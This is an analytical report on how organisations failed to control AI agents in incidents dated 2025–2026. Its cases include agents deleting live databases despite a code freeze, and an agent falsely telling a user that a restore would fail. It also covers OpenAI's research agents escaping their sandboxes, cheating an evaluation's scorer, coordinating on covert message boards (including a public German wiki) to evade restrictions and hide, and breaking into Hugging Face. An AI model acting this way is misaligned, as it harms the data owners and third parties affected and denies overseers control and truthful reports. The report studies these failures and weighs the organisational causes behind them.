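| Logs or warnings that nobody read or pursued | Knight's 97 emails; Société Générale's 74 alerts | Much worse, because the harm may be over before anyone looks |
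| "Test" systems linked to live ones | Microsoft's test environment; Knight's test data in 2011 | Worse, because a test error can spread before anyone notices |
| Auditors who checked that a control existed and not that it worked | Knight's compliance reviews | Somewhat worse, because systems change faster than reviews |

The loss from a continuing fault is roughly r × (t₁ + t₂), where r is the damage per minute, t₁ is the time people take to notice the fault and t₂ is the time they take to stop it. Faster software raises r without making people any quicker. Kerviel built his final position over 16 days, so a manager who read the trade database once a week would have had at least two chances to catch it, while a manager at Knight who checked the router once an hour could have missed the entire failure.

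Speed also makes a lack of separation far more dangerous. The inspectors found that Kerviel and the assistant made 1,071 fictitious entries over about two and a half years, whereas Knight's router completed nearly 1,500 trades a second.

The effect of speed is less certain for leftover access and linked test systems. Microsoft's attackers first had to find the old application, and a program that tries every permission it holds could do this much sooner. But many forgotten permissions don't give access to anything important, however quickly they are found.

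Audits fail mostly because the system changes between reviews. Knight's description of its controls was still incomplete almost a year after it was due. A team like Microsoft's Copilot Cowork group, which merged 1,211 changes in one day, could make even an accurate description outdated within a day.

Fast software can also help with unread warnings. No one at Société Générale saw the 74 alerts together, but a short program that counted them by trader could have flagged Kerviel to a manager months before the final bet. The manager would still have had to ask someone other than Kerviel to explain them.

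## What has gone wrong when companies let agents act on their own systems?

Unlike Knight Capital's router, which could only follow the code on its servers, an AI agent chooses its own steps. Since July 2025, several agents have deleted live data that nobody had asked them to touch. Public accounts of these incidents come mostly from the people who lost the data, the companies that supplied the tools, and employees who spoke to reporters anonymously. These sources tend to agree on the damage but disagree about who was at fault.

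### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for business-software companies, was testing a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a "code and action freeze", a ban on any change to the live system. According to Lemkin's posts, which Fortune reported, the agent deleted the live database anyway. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

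The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version wouldn't work. Lemkin recovered the data by hand. He later told Fortune that knowing more about AI's false statements would not have prevented the deletion, but would have been a reason to check the agent's account of it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The agent was working in the development environment, where programmers try out changes, but it could reach the production database, which holds live data. Lemkin's freeze was an instruction to change nothing, and it did not remove the agent's ability to make changes. Replit responded by automatically separating development from production, improving its restore function and starting work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

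### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental firms. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent from Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the product for testing changes, when it came across a credential that didn't work. Founder Jer Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

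The agent used an access token it had found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, and Crane writes that nobody there knew it also allowed deletions. Abdelwahab's reply for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, points out that narrower tokens were available. But it concedes that Railway's set-up process didn't make the choice obvious, and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

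PocketOS's ordinary backups disappeared along with the data, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

The missing data still existed. Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, and Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not say whether it could recover anything. Sarah Bedell of Railway said much of the delay occurred because a support engineer believed someone was already working on the case (Chandler, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*). Railway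 eventually restored the data, as Tom's Hardware also reports in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

The wait for a good copy of the data probably did more harm to the car-rental firms than the nine-second deletion, which got most of the attention. Nobody could have stopped the deletion in time, so the size of the loss depended on how quickly someone could find a good copy. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, and the company has now added the same delay to the interface the agent used.

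### Smaller cases, and one from Sweden

Confusion between test and live systems has caused trouble elsewhere. Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online course platform, was using Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website when it deleted the platform's live database, which held years of course data. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) traces the deletion to a set-up mistake on a new laptop, which left the software unable to tell the real system from duplicates. Amazon's support staff helped restore the data within about a day. Grigorev admitted relying too much on the agent, and then added safeguards outside it: more backups, daily tests of restoring them and protection against deletion.

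In July 2026 the AI model Claude Opus 5 wiped a developer's live database after mistaking it for the test one, according to Antipov's Russian trade press article *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (2026). Backups saved only part of the data. The OECD's online monitor of AI incidents lists another case from that summer under the title *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026). A configuration error had given a Meta model internet access during a security test, and the model got into another company's computer system but did no damage.

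The most prominent deletion since September is also the one least clearly caused by an agent. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished new season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* weeks before its premiere on November 22. The newspaper's sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server. The channel, TV4, postponed the season until 2027. Its program director, Mia Lindqvist, blamed the "human factor" and said that no AI agent had acted independently. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, notes that this statement doesn't rule out AI involvement. For example, a person could have told an agent to clear the wrong folder.

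An unsupervised AI agent reportedly deleted the entire edit of a TV show weeks before release, and nobody has reported what the agent's job was (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*). Lindqvist said the big problem was a backup that didn't work. The raw footage survived, but Mastiff has to edit the whole season again. If the backup had worked, the newspaper might never have heard of the deletion.

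### Amazon's cloud, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the company's own agent, Kiro, change a live system. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times (*Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*) that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. It affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending on AWS.

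Employees told the newspaper that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them. Such changes normally require a second person's approval, but the engineers in this case didn't need it. One senior employee described two recent outages of this kind as small but "entirely foreseeable".

Amazon rejected the newspaper's account of the cause. It attributed the interruption to user error, a misconfigured role, which it said could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon added that the fault affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. The Financial Times noted that an unrelated AWS outage in October 2025 was far more serious, taking ChatGPT and many other services offline.

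The two sides also seem to contradict each other about a second incident, which three employees linked to an older tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon publicly called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but it had told the newspaper that "both instances" were user error and that the second had no impact on a customer-facing AWS service. Both statements can be true if the second incident affected only internal systems.

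After the December outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. Employees described a second approval as normal, but the change suggests it had not been compulsory for everyone.

### Amazon's shop, March 2026

In early March 2026 Amazon's shopping site and app failed for nearly six hours. Customers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts. Amazon blamed a faulty software deployment. This was one of four serious incidents in one week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026).

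Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, asked engineers to attend a meeting about the outages. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Roytburg reports that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting, and that the newspaper saw both versions.

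Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said the underlying problem, which it called unrelated to AI, was that its systems let one team's mistake spread further than it should have. It also said the Financial Times had corrected parts of its first report.

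Amazon's reply doesn't fully answer the briefing note, because it covers only one week of incidents, while the note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. Amazon could have had one AI-related incident that week and several more in the preceding months.

The Financial Times and Amazon also disagree about who must approve such changes. The Financial Times reported from Treadwell's note that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Treadwell may have proposed a rule that the company never adopted, though neither side has said so. Roytburg also cites CNBC's report that Treadwell planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop, which could mean extra approvals or just slower releases.

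### Meta, March 2026

A Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. The engineer expected a private answer. Instead the agent posted its reply on the forum without the engineer's approval, according to an incident report that The Information saw. The advice was wrong, and another employee followed it. For nearly two hours afterwards, staff could see sensitive company and user data they had no permission to view, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

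Meta confirmed the incident and said that "no user data was mishandled". Its spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, said the agent took no technical action beyond posting bad advice, which a person could also have done. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* reports this response but adds that a person might have tested the advice further before sharing it.

The agent only needed to be able to post on a forum to contribute to this exposure. An employee with wider permissions then changed access to the data. Limiting what the agent could change would not have helped, but requiring a check on the employee's change might have. Nobody has reported whether Meta had such a check.

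### Did the AI do it?

Amazon is right that the engineer's permissions were a cause of the December outage, since a narrower role would have stopped the agent from deleting the environment. But by the employees' account, the agent made the drastic choice to delete it, and Amazon's phrase "user error" leaves that out.

An access rule that works for engineers may also be too loose for their agents. An engineer might hold an excessive permission for years without harm because it would never occur to them to use it, but an agent that inherits the permission may use it on its first day.

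Blaming the AI leaves out even more, because somebody gave the engineer that role and somebody allowed changes without a second approval. Those people, unlike the agent, can prevent a repeat. Amazon also sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to prefer user error as the explanation. Some of the employees who spoke to the Financial Times were sceptical about AI tools, which Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use every week. Neither Amazon's commercial interest nor the employees' scepticism proves that anyone was wrong.

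Amazon's distinction between AI that writes bad code and AI that gives bad advice is useful to its engineers, although Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about the company's cloud business, is sarcastic about it. A code reviewer may catch bad code, but when an AI's bad advice comes from an old wiki, someone has to correct the wiki.

In November 2026, a wave of outages that headlines blamed on AI hit US banks, airlines, Microsoft and the National Security Agency. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, reports that bank executives and agency officials told Congress that AI models had found serious security flaws and organisations had rushed to install too many patches at once. Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, also traces some of the outages to faulty patches, while Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, thinks the outages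 probably weren't connected. These explanations concern change control, not agents with too much access, so a bank that responded by restricting its agents would be fixing the wrong problem.

### Exempt units or ordinary rules?

Most reports don't mention which of a company's ordinary controls applied to the people using the agent.

| Case | Agent's access | Approval before it acted | Exempt from ordinary controls? |
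|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Live database, reachable from the development environment | Lemkin had demanded it, but nothing enforced it | No company unit, just one customer's test |
| AWS | The engineer's own permissions | None from a second person | Yes in practice, since such changes normally need a second approval |
| Amazon's shop | An internal wiki | Not reported | Not reported |
| Meta | An internal forum | None from the engineer who asked the question | Not reported |
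| PocketOS | The whole Railway account, through the token | None | No separate unit reported |
| *The Challenge Sverige* | The production server, according to *Aftonbladet*'s sources | Not reported | Not reported |

The AWS outage most closely resembles a failure in an exempt unit. If Amazon didn't expect the engineer to have such broad permissions, the managers responsible for the exemption didn't know about it. An exemption can also develop while the written rule stays in place, as happened with JPMorgan's risk limits. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so heavily that they "stop reviewing the code altogether".

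Leaving aside OpenAI's incident with its own research agents in 2026, none of these cases involves a team with a written exemption like StrongDM's. This is weak evidence that such teams are safe, because there are few of them and they have little reason to publicise their failures.

The reports also describe single agents rather than fleets, which matters because a small risk per task becomes a large one over many tasks. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of deleting something important on each task. An engineer who gives agents ten tasks a day would see such a deletion about once every 27 years on average. A fleet that runs 10,000 tasks a day would have roughly a 10% chance of one every day and a 95% chance within a month (1 − 0.99999^300,000). This assumes that the tasks fail independently. If they share a misleading instruction or a token with too many permissions, many failures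 may occur at once after long periods with none.

### An agent's confession

After the deletion at PocketOS, Crane asked the agent why. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane presented this as a written confession, and much of the press coverage repeated it. Replit's agent similarly said it had panicked.

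These statements are not evidence of motive. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* explains that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and from the conversation so far, and that agents can be sycophantic. A user who has just lost a database and demands an explanation is therefore likely to get an apology. The agent's explanation may be correct, but it is no more reliable than its other statements, and Replit's agent was wrong even about whether Lemkin could restore the data.

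An investigator can still use an agent's confession as a list of things to check. PocketOS's agent quoted a rule against destructive commands, and Crane found that the rule matched Cursor's published instructions and PocketOS's own project rules. So the rule existed but didn't prevent the deletion. The record of the agent's commands is much better evidence than its apology, because the software logs the commands as the agent acts.

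### Who tells the story

Crane published his account after contacting lawyers but before Railway had recovered the data. It contains five criticisms of Railway, a long section on Cursor and little about PocketOS's own choices. When a reader objected, Crane acknowledged that keeping a production key on a company computer had been a mistake, according to PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026). Abdelwahab's reply admits several faults but also promotes Railway's newer products for agents. Both accounts are useful, especially where the writer admits something embarrassing.

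Incident databases help people find such accounts but add little checking. The AI Incident Database groups press reports under numbered incidents and uses words like "reportedly" in its titles. Its entry for PocketOS includes the PC Gamer article, which mostly retells Crane's post, so the post, the article and the database entry amount to one witness's account.

The summaries in the OECD's monitor are less cautious because an AI model writes them. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* files the car-rental software company under real estate. It also reports a 30-hour outage and significant data loss, but Crane's 30 hours was how long Railway had gone without giving a definite answer about recovery, and Railway restored the data. *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), also from the monitor, attributes the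 exposure to a "rogue AI agent" and leaves out the employee who followed its advice. The monitor labels these texts as AI-generated, but a researcher who used thousands of downloaded entries to count causes would still include their errors in the count.

### Causes without rates

Case reports show how a failure can happen. The Replit, PocketOS and Grigorev deletions all began during work that was not supposed to affect live data, but the agent had access to it anyway. The damage then depended heavily on whether a working backup existed and whether anyone knew about it. A company can check its own agents' access and its backups without knowing how common these problems are elsewhere.

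The reports can't show how often agents fail. The security company Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents did damage without any attacker. Chandler cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's count of 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which AI systems took covert, deceptive or unrequested actions. The number of public cases depends on how many tasks agents carry out, how likely a task is to cause damage, and how likely the public is to hear about the damage, and nobody outside the companies knows any of the three.

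Suppose agents had run a billion tasks. If the public hears about one damaging case in 100, then 188 public cases mean there were 18,800 in total, or about one for every 53,000 tasks. If the public hears about only one in 10,000, there was about one for every 530 tasks. A company could reasonably accept the first rate for many jobs, but would be foolish to accept the second for most. A rise in public cases also doesn't necessarily mean that agents are causing damage more often. If public cases double while the use of agents triples, the rate per task has fallen by a third, provided that the share of cases that become public stays the same.

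Publicity also makes q much higher for some cases than for others. A deleted television season makes the news, while a deletion that an engineer reverses in five minutes probably doesn't. Public cases therefore make the typical failure look worse than it is, even though most failures never become public.

Surveys avoid some of this bias. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey in which four in five organisations had experienced outages caused by AI code. But a company with one such outage in two years counts the same as one with an outage every week, and nearly all companies have had outages caused by code that people wrote.

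A fair comparison needs data on both AI and human work. Nolan cites a December 2025 analysis by CodeRabbit, a code-review company, of 470 open-source pull requests. It found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in human-written code. The models have improved since then, and the analysis counted faults in proposed code, most of which would never have caused an outage.

Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Amazon tracks how many of its developers use AI each week, so it could probably also count the live changes that agents and people make, and how many of each cause an incident, but its replies to the newspaper did not include these figures.

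## Why did OpenAI not stop its own research agents sooner in 2026?

In July 2026, several hundred AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI has published much more about this incident than Amazon has about its outages, including a dated record of what its staff had noticed beforehand. About six weeks before the break-in, one team saw agents gaining access they were not meant to have. Two weeks before the break-in, on-call staff investigated an alert about the agents and advised that the test could continue.

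### How OpenAI ran the tests

The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can find and use security flaws in software. OpenAI invited two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in early July, some with budgets large enough to run for days. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now a public product.

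OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, in a sandbox with no internet access. But the agents needed software packages, so OpenAI connected the sandboxes to an internal package store. According to OpenAI's August 26 technical report on the incident, many research workloads used the same credential to reach the store. Supposedly isolated agents could find each other's files there.

These tests lacked safeguards that OpenAI's customer products have, including filters that block dangerous hacking requests, standing instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI also had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most of its internal coding agents, but not in the ExploitGym evaluations. In practice, the evaluations were exempt from some of OpenAI's ordinary controls, although the exemption applied to a type of work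 and not to a chartered team like StrongDM's.

OpenAI had a good reason for part of this exemption, because a filter that blocks hacking would make a hacking test useless. But a monitor that only alerts staff would not change an agent's score, and OpenAI's only explanation for not having one is that monitoring had focused more on coding agents than on research.

### What staff knew and decided

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

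| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew or decided |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file | OpenAI reports no response |
| Late May | Agents exchanged messages and used the internet without permission | An internal team saw instances of both |
| June 27 | Agents probed OpenAI's research network | On-call staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run, found the message board and advised that the run need not stop |
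| July 4–5 | Heavy agent traffic took the package store offline | Responders found that it had been compromised, opened a security incident and shut it down |
| July 7 | New ExploitGym runs began | OpenAI had rebuilt the store and approved a restart |
| July 8 | Agents regained internet access and set up a new message board | OpenAI did not notice |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromised Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
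| July 16–17 | | Hugging Face announced the break-in; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | Agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own infrastructure | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff began stopping the evaluation |
| July 20–21 | | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, told Hugging Face and then told the public |

The second breakout came only two days after staff had cleaned up the first, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI's two accounts, published on the same day, differ slightly on how much blame the company should take. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses "should" instead of "could".

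Even on July 19, staff responded slowly compared with how fast the agents acted. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. Knight Capital had the same problem in 2012, when its staff could see something was wrong but had no quick way to stop it.

### The size of the attack

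Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the new message board between July 8 and July 13. They sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the lowest number that "tens of thousands" normally means, 6% used the board and 3.5% joined the attack. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

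The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. The company had gone to the police before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

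OpenAI did not deliberately end the attack. Early on July 12, many of the agents stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but think some outside process probably killed the agents. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. OpenAI learned a week later that its agents had been there.

### Tasks that nobody had solved

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of them (22%). These made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other, since (93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

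OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and its agents rarely gave up. The longer they worked, the more likely they were to look for a way around the task and to find the message board. OpenAI could have partly foreseen this, because ExploitGym's creators had estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs might be impossible to break in the intended way. It could have removed the most doubtful tasks or given the agents an acceptable way to report that a task was broken.

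Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to get the right answers by cheating. They kept going because they expected the scoring program to also check how they had got them. According to Wijk and colleagues, the main motive for attacking Hugging Face was to learn more about that program. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the agents' search for solutions. Most of the agents that joined at the busiest time had expressed both motives. But OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

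Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, criticises OpenAI for not publishing the instructions it gave the agents. The outside investigators examined those instructions and found that they clearly told each agent to use only the intended security flaw, so a badly worded prompt is unlikely to explain the attack.

### Did the knowledge stay in one team?

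OpenAI's main explanation for its late response is that the people in charge didn't know enough. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant, although an internal team had seen signs of it in late May. If they had known, they might have recognised the outage as the latest event in a two-month-old pattern.

This is probably true, but OpenAI's own timeline suggests that the failure was worse than one team keeping something to itself. The on-call staff who investigated the June 27 alert had also found the message board and traced it to an ExploitGym run. So OpenAI's incident responders knew where the board came from eight days before the leaders of incident response needed that information. A search of the previous two weeks' alerts would probably have found it.

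This may have been fairly common knowledge among researchers too. Several told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May, though some may have learned this only from the later investigation. If they knew at the time, OpenAI had much the same problem as Société Générale, where many people each saw a few of the alerts about one trader and nobody put them together.

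### An event that fitted no category

OpenAI also admits that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. This may explain the advice on June 27. During a hacking test, software probing the company's network can look like evidence that the test is working, even though it would be a clear sign of trouble in most departments.

OpenAI has not published the on-call staff's reasons, or how many similar alerts they handled in a normal month. If there were dozens, stopping a run for each one would have badly disrupted the research. But besides probing, the staff had found agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanging messages and using the package store to move around the network. If the run had been stopped, OpenAI could also have easily restarted it a few days later.

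The July 5 incident, by contrast, clearly fitted the category of a security breach, and the security team handled it as one. The team quickly closed the weakness, withdrew the shared credential from new workloads and told the package store's supplier about the flaw. These steps were sensible, but they dealt with the route the agents had used and not with the agents themselves.

OpenAI let its agents back in after the June compromise of the package store, and the same research model that took part in it also took part in the July attack. This was unwise, just as it would be unwise for a company to let a temporary worker back in two days after discovering that the worker had copied a master key. The company should change the locks and find out what the worker was doing.

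This seems the strongest of the organisational explanations, because it can account for both the June 27 advice and the July 7 restart. A lack of knowledge explains only the restart, since the on-call staff in June knew about the message board and still advised against stopping. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate such behaviour and who can stop a run.

### Was there pressure to restart?

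ExploitGym runs resumed two days after the security incident began, possibly because somebody wanted results. OpenAI competes with Anthropic and Google to release better models, and it uses these evaluations to decide what safeguards a model needs before release.

Nothing published so far shows that such pressure affected the decision. OpenAI writes only that evaluations resumed with the fixes in place. Wijk and colleagues record that OpenAI gave its approval on July 7, but not who gave it or why. The speed of the restart is weak evidence of pressure, because a team under none might also have restarted within two days if it believed it had fixed the fault.

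A record of the decision would explain much of why OpenAI did not stop its agents sooner, if it showed who asked for the restart, who approved it and whether either of them knew about the events of May and June. In August, after a public disaster, OpenAI paused some of its training and accepted delays to its research, but this does not show that it would have done the same on July 7.

### Were the models to blame?

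OpenAI gives a lot of attention to misalignment, meaning that the models pursued goals their developers did not intend. It lists four patterns: cheating to earn a reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission and taking on other agents' goals.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task or unethical, but most of them carried on. A few refused. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, none of which did so. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, or that they had no way to do it. A company therefore can't expect a fleet to report its own misconduct, although giving agents an obvious way to contact a person would be easy and might help a little.

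Misalignment explains why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but not why OpenAI took so long to stop them. It is also partly linked to the organisational failure. OpenAI trained the research model during May and June, while agents had access to the message board and the internet. In one of the training runs behind that model, serious unauthorised communication rose sharply, and OpenAI found cases in which training had rewarded agents for getting around restrictions. If staff had acted on what they saw in late May, the model might have behaved better in July.

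Missing safeguards also mattered. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. OpenAI designed the test itself and with hindsight, which is reason for some caution about the exact figure. Still, such a large difference suggests that the same model would have been much less dangerous under controls OpenAI already had.

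OpenAI also estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be right, but an alert on June 27 had already reached the on-call staff, who let the run continue.

### What the outside investigators could examine

METR and Redwood's investigation is the best independent source on what the agents did, but it did not examine why OpenAI's staff acted as they did. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions for it to answer, all about the models, their instructions and their behaviour. OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were out of scope.

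OpenAI also limited the investigation to a narrow period, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data came from July 7 or later. That period excluded the sightings in May and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems on July 19. The investigators spent six days on site over three visits and talked to nine researchers in some depth. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report, but they could indicate whether important material was missing. They state that OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those they mark.

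The three investigators also had far too many transcripts to read by hand in six days, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They openly acknowledged that they had found several errors in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them.

OpenAI improved the investigators' access over time. It had planned a single two-day visit but invited them back twice. By OpenAI's estimate, the transcripts they had after the second visit covered about 30% of the relevant agent activity. On the third visit, OpenAI gave them enough transcripts to cover a little over 90%.

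Critics think the investigation was still inadequate. In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), the policy researcher Peter Wildeford compares it to a plane-crash inquiry in which the wreckage is already gone and investigators have days to read thousands of pages. Representative Greg Casar told OpenAI that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope". Senator Blumenthal wrote in a September 9 letter that OpenAI may have limited the audit by allowing access to only one week of data (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). The agreed period was 18 days, but the data did cover only about a week.

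David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, made the more general objection to Nolan that groups like METR have a reason not to upset AI companies, because they depend on them for future access. Wijk and colleagues partly accept this. They knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and they acknowledge that this influenced some of their judgement calls about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, and their report is unflattering to OpenAI's models. But the arrangement would be much less suitable for judging OpenAI's managers, because they decide whether METR can come back.

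For now, the account of who knew what comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings, but OpenAI had hired CrowdStrike as an adviser. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the June 27 decision, because the decision makes the company look bad. To find out why staff made that decision, an investigator would need the on-call notes, the request to restart and interviews with the people involved.

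### The German wiki

OpenAI's August reports left out another episode from the same spring. Starting in May, its agents used DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers, as a message board to share test answers, ways around OpenAI's restrictions and ways to hide what they were doing. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports about 17,000 posts on a site that had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages over six weeks, under 3,700 different names.

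Outside researchers found the posts in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. Reuters published the story on September 4. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, by Seetharaman and Satter, reports that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Four people told the reporters that some OpenAI investigators wanted to look into the wider pattern but met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation. It said the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so did not belong in a report about that incident.

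OpenAI is right that the two episodes were separate, but they happened at around the same time, and in both its agents set up message boards without permission. The episode on the public wiki is relevant to understanding the July attack, especially because the wiki's moderator had been deleting the agents' pages since June.

It is unclear when anyone at OpenAI first noticed. Nolan reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site. The researchers took this as a sign that employees had found the agents and shut them down. But Seetharaman and Satter report that the employees visited after the episode. If Nolan's order of events is right, somebody at OpenAI may have stopped these agents without the people responsible for the others finding out.

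OpenAI confirmed the episode the day after the Reuters story. In a statement quoted in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, it wrote that its disclosure practices "need to expand" and promised a framework for reporting such incidents. The EU code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that a wiki full of agents is not clearly either. OpenAI sent the European Commission a report on the wiki, but the Commission would not tell reporters when it arrived.

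### Anthropic and Meta

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Meta model that got into another company's system after a configuration error may be one of these cases. Wijk and colleagues add that other companies' agents have set up improvised message boards.

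These disclosures make it less likely that something peculiar to OpenAI's models caused the attack. They don't show whether Anthropic or Meta would have handled the warnings better. That comparison would require each company to publish when its staff first noticed the behaviour, who they told and how long the test kept running afterwards. OpenAI's timeline has gaps, but it covers most of this. Its staff first noticed the behaviour in late May, and its agents were still running on July 19.

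## What should agents be allowed to touch, and under whose name?

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token with far more permissions than its owner realised. OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents found each other's files partly because many workloads shared one credential. Narrower access would probably have prevented the PocketOS deletion and would at least have made it harder for OpenAI's agents to find each other. Most controls that narrow access are much older than AI agents, and several barely slow a team down.

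### A register and separate identities

Suppose the web shop that overcharged its Norwegian customers now runs a fleet of 200 agents, one of which pays refunds. A register would list that agent's purpose, the data it may use and a named owner. Koch and Wellbrock recommend giving each agent a one-page charter that also covers the actions it must never take and how to shut it down. The register prevents orphaned agents, such as one that still pays refunds two years after the engineer who set it up has left.

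Writing a registry entry might take an hour, so for agents that last only a minute, a team can register a template once and let software record each copy.

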